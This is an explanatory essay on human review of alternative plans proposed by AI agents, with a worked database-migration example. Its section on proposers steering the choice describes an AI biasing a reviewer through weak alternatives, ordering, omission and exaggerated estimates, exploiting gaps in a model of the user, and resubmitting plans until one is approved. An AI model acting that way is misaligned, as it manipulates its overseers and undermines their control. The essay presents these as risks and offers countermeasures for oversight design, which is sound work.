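Some software teams already have several agents attempt the same job. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an online shop that wants to add refunds. The team writes one specification and sends it to three agents. The specification requires the shop to pay a refund only once if a customer's request arrives twice with the same key.

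One agent has the database reject any repeated key. Another uses a lock in a separate system so only one request can proceed at a time. The third checks for an earlier refund and pays if it finds none. A reviewer can discard the third, because if two requests arrive together, both checks could find no earlier refund and the refund would be paid twice. The first is simpler than the second, which adds another system to maintain but works when the data are spread over several databases.

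The reviewer can reject the faulty version because the specification includes the words "only once". If the request had just been to add refunds, all three versions would have looked equally plausible. But an error in the specification can affect all three agents. If its author had forgotten about repeated requests, all the agents might have ignored them, and comparing the results might not have revealed the problem.

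The example is invented, and Díaz and colleagues don't test whether teams choose better this way. They do point out that when several agents run at once, separate working folders stop them from overwriting one another's files, but the agents may still share databases and other services. If a company rehearsed plans A, B and C in parallel on one test database, each rehearsal could spoil the others.

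Another approach is to offer choices within a single plan. In the *Multi-Path Plan Generator*, a design pattern from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, the agent presents several options at each step and adapts later steps to the user's answers. The user does not have to read complete plans, but must choose how to copy the data before seeing how that choice affects the switch, and may start answering frequent questions without thinking. CSIRO lists the extra communication as a drawback and reports no test with users.

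### The best-looking plan is partly lucky

A plan can look good because it is good or because the reviewer has misjudged it. Choosing the best-looking plan selects for both.

Let V be a plan's true value and E the error in the reviewer's judgement, so that the plan appears to be worth V + E. Assume that V and E are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The apparent values then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of three draws from a normal distribution is on average 0.846 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen plan appears better than average by

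0.846 × √2 ≈ 1.20.

Because V and E vary equally, the reviewer gains about 0.6 standard deviations of true value and overestimates the chosen plan by the same amount. Choosing from three plans is still worthwhile in this model, but the reviewer should expect a worse result than the estimate. If the reviewer chooses plan B for its estimated five-minute interruption, the company should warn customers of a longer one.

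The model overstates how well reviewers judge plans. With equal variances, it predicts that a person comparing two plans would pick the better one 75% of the time, but Planorama's participants did so only 52% to 56% of the time. The true gain from choosing among three plans is 0.846ρ, where ρ is the correlation between apparent and true value. Planorama's rates correspond to a ρ of roughly 0.06 to 0.18, and so to a gain of only 0.05 to 0.15. Noise in that study probably makes participants look worse at judging than they were, but the benefit of choosing still depends on how well the reviewer can judge.

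Extreme errors may also be more common than a normal distribution implies. For example, the version of plan B that didn't mirror new writes would look cheapest, so the validity checks described earlier should come before the comparison.

Automated ranking can make the problem worse, because a program can compare far more plans than a person. In notes on an AI safety forum, Eli sketches a system that generates hundreds or even millions of plans, ranks them with a model of the user's preferences and shows the user the highest-rated ones. It would explain each plan and point out consequences the user might dislike. In the simple model above, the best-looking of a million plans would be overestimated by about 3.4 standard deviations. Eli recognises that the planner could find plans that exploit gaps in the model of the user, and that the user would be helpless if the AI worked against them. Eli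 also suggests preferring reversible plans, which is sensible for any list because it limits the harm from a wrong choice.

### How a proposer can steer the choice

A proposer that controls the list can influence the decision without hiding anything in the plan it favours. Suppose that it favours plan A:

| Method | Example | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Weak alternatives | put plan A beside A2 and a careless version of plan B | have a separate system write and repair each plan |
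| Order | always list plan A first | let a program shuffle the plans |
| Omission | never mention batches | ask another proposer, or an engineer, for a list of methods |
| Biased estimates | exaggerate plan B's outage | take the figures from a rehearsal or another source |

With the earlier scores, a reviewer who weights outage at 70% and effort at 30% would give plan A a total of 6.2 and plan B 2.8, where lower is better. If the proposer shows only A, A2 and D, the reviewer has to accept a total of about 6.2 or refuse. If the proposer includes plan B but lists its outage score as 6 instead of 1, plan B's total rises to 6.3, and a careful reviewer will choose plan A.

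A model can steer the user's choice without having a secret aim. One that nearly always writes overnight copies may describe plan A in detail and the other plans carelessly because it has seen fewer examples of the others. Training can have the same effect, because developers who reward a model whenever a user approves a plan also reward any arrangement of the list that makes approval more likely. A company doesn't need to know whether the steering is deliberate, since the countermeasures work the same way in both cases.

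Shuffling the plans is the weakest countermeasure. It stops the proposer from deciding which plan comes first, but the experiment with economics papers suggests that readers still favour the first item. The choice in a single migration may therefore be as biased as before, though in a random direction.

### A review procedure

These considerations lead to a procedure for the migration, which would follow the earlier steps for drafting and checking plans. Researchers have tested parts of it separately, mostly on simpler tasks:

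| Step | In the migration | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use independent proposers | two companies' models draft plans without seeing each other's, and an engineer lists known methods | pairs of models found slightly more solutions to puzzles; the effect on reviewers is untested |
| Fill in the same fields for every plan | outage, damage from a failure, way back, assumptions | mixed results in small studies of finished work |
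| Give each plan a critic | a system with access to test results looks for a step that would fail | a critic with no new information didn't help; an automated check caught most planted dangerous commands |
| Randomise the order | a program shuffles the plans | the advantage of first place is well supported for lists of papers, but untested for plans |
| Offer "none of these" | the reviewer can refuse every plan and say why | allowing answers outside the list made people less accurate at labelling pictures |
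| Review again after a departure | the software stops the agent before it leaves the approved plan | enforcing smaller goals helped in a simulated household; renewed approval is untested |

Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure. Giving the critics independent facts is probably the most valuable part, and also the most work, since somebody has to build a test copy of the database.

The comparison could look like this:

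| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | one night | a few minutes | a few minutes for each group |
| A failure affects | every customer | every customer | one group at first |
| Going back after the switch | copy back everyone's new records | copy back everyone's new records | copy back one group's new records |
| Must be true | nobody needs the service that night | the old system can take extra load | the application can send groups to different systems |

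The table has no overall score, because a score would hide the choice the reviewer is supposed to make. Whoever fills it in should mark each entry as measured, estimated or unknown. Knowing what is unknown is useful to the reviewer, and a proposer asked to fill every cell may well invent something. After choosing a plan from the table, the reviewer should spend most of the remaining time reading it in full, along with its critic's comments.

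The company can also test the critics by planting faults in the plans. An engineer could remove the mirroring step from plan B, or change plan A so that copying starts before the service stops, and see whether the critic catches the fault. If a critic misses five of ten planted faults, reviewers shouldn't rely on its approval of the real plans.

### Refusing every plan

The reviewer must be able to refuse the whole list. Having to choose from a list helped people label pictures, but it could lead a reviewer to approve a migration plan that loses the company's data. The agent shouldn't change the database until the reviewer approves a plan, and silence shouldn't count as approval.

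Reviewers should give a reason when they refuse. Choosing one of three plans gives the system at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information about what the reviewer wants. Critics of Drexler's model similarly argue that a selection from even a very long list provides little information. A comment such as "our largest customer works at night" provides much more, because it rules out plan A and every variation of it.

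The agent also shouldn't keep submitting plans until the reviewer accepts one. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of accepting any faulty plan. If the agent submits five faulty plans and the reviewer judges each independently, the chance that the reviewer accepts at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. With each new plan, the agent should therefore state what it has changed and how that addresses the reviewer's reason for refusing the last one. After two refusals, an engineer should take over or restate the goal.

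Refusing has to be easy too. If approval takes one click and refusal means filling in a long form, the design favours approval. A refusal should need no more than one sentence of explanation.

### When the agent departs from the plan

Approval should cover a list of actions and some limits, such as an outage of no more than six hours. If the agent needs to take an action that isn't on the list or is about to exceed a limit, the software should stop it and ask. Díaz and colleagues describe a useful format for this request, with the question, the options, the part of the specification that leaves the matter open and the consequences of each option. The team records the answer so that other agents don't have to ask.

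Suppose the reviewer approves plan B and the mirroring then overloads the old system. The agent stops mirroring and leaves customers on the old system. It can ask the reviewer whether to try again at a quieter time or switch to plan C. The alternatives from the first review are useful again, provided a critic checks plan C against the new situation.

Stopping isn't always safe, however. If plan A's final check fails at four in the morning, waiting for a reviewer to wake up prolongs the outage. The approved plan should specify what the agent does at every point where waiting would cause harm. For example, if the copy hasn't passed its check by five o'clock, the agent restarts the old system. This needs no new review because it is part of the approved plan.

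### When one plan is enough

Most tasks don't need alternative plans. Díaz and colleagues don't require a written specification for mechanical edits, such as fixing a typo, and these edits don't need alternatives either. One plan is also usually enough if the work is easy to undo, or if a program can check the result before it affects anyone.

A rough calculation can settle other cases. Suppose reading two more plans takes 20 minutes and has a 10% chance of leading to a better choice. If the better choice saves ten minutes of work, the expected gain is one minute, so the extra reading isn't worthwhile. If it spares every customer an eight-hour outage, the expected gain is 48 minutes of service per customer for 20 minutes of one engineer's time.

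A single plan may also be appropriate for an important task if there is no time to compare alternatives, if the company's rules allow only one method, or if the answer to a short question has already ruled out the others.
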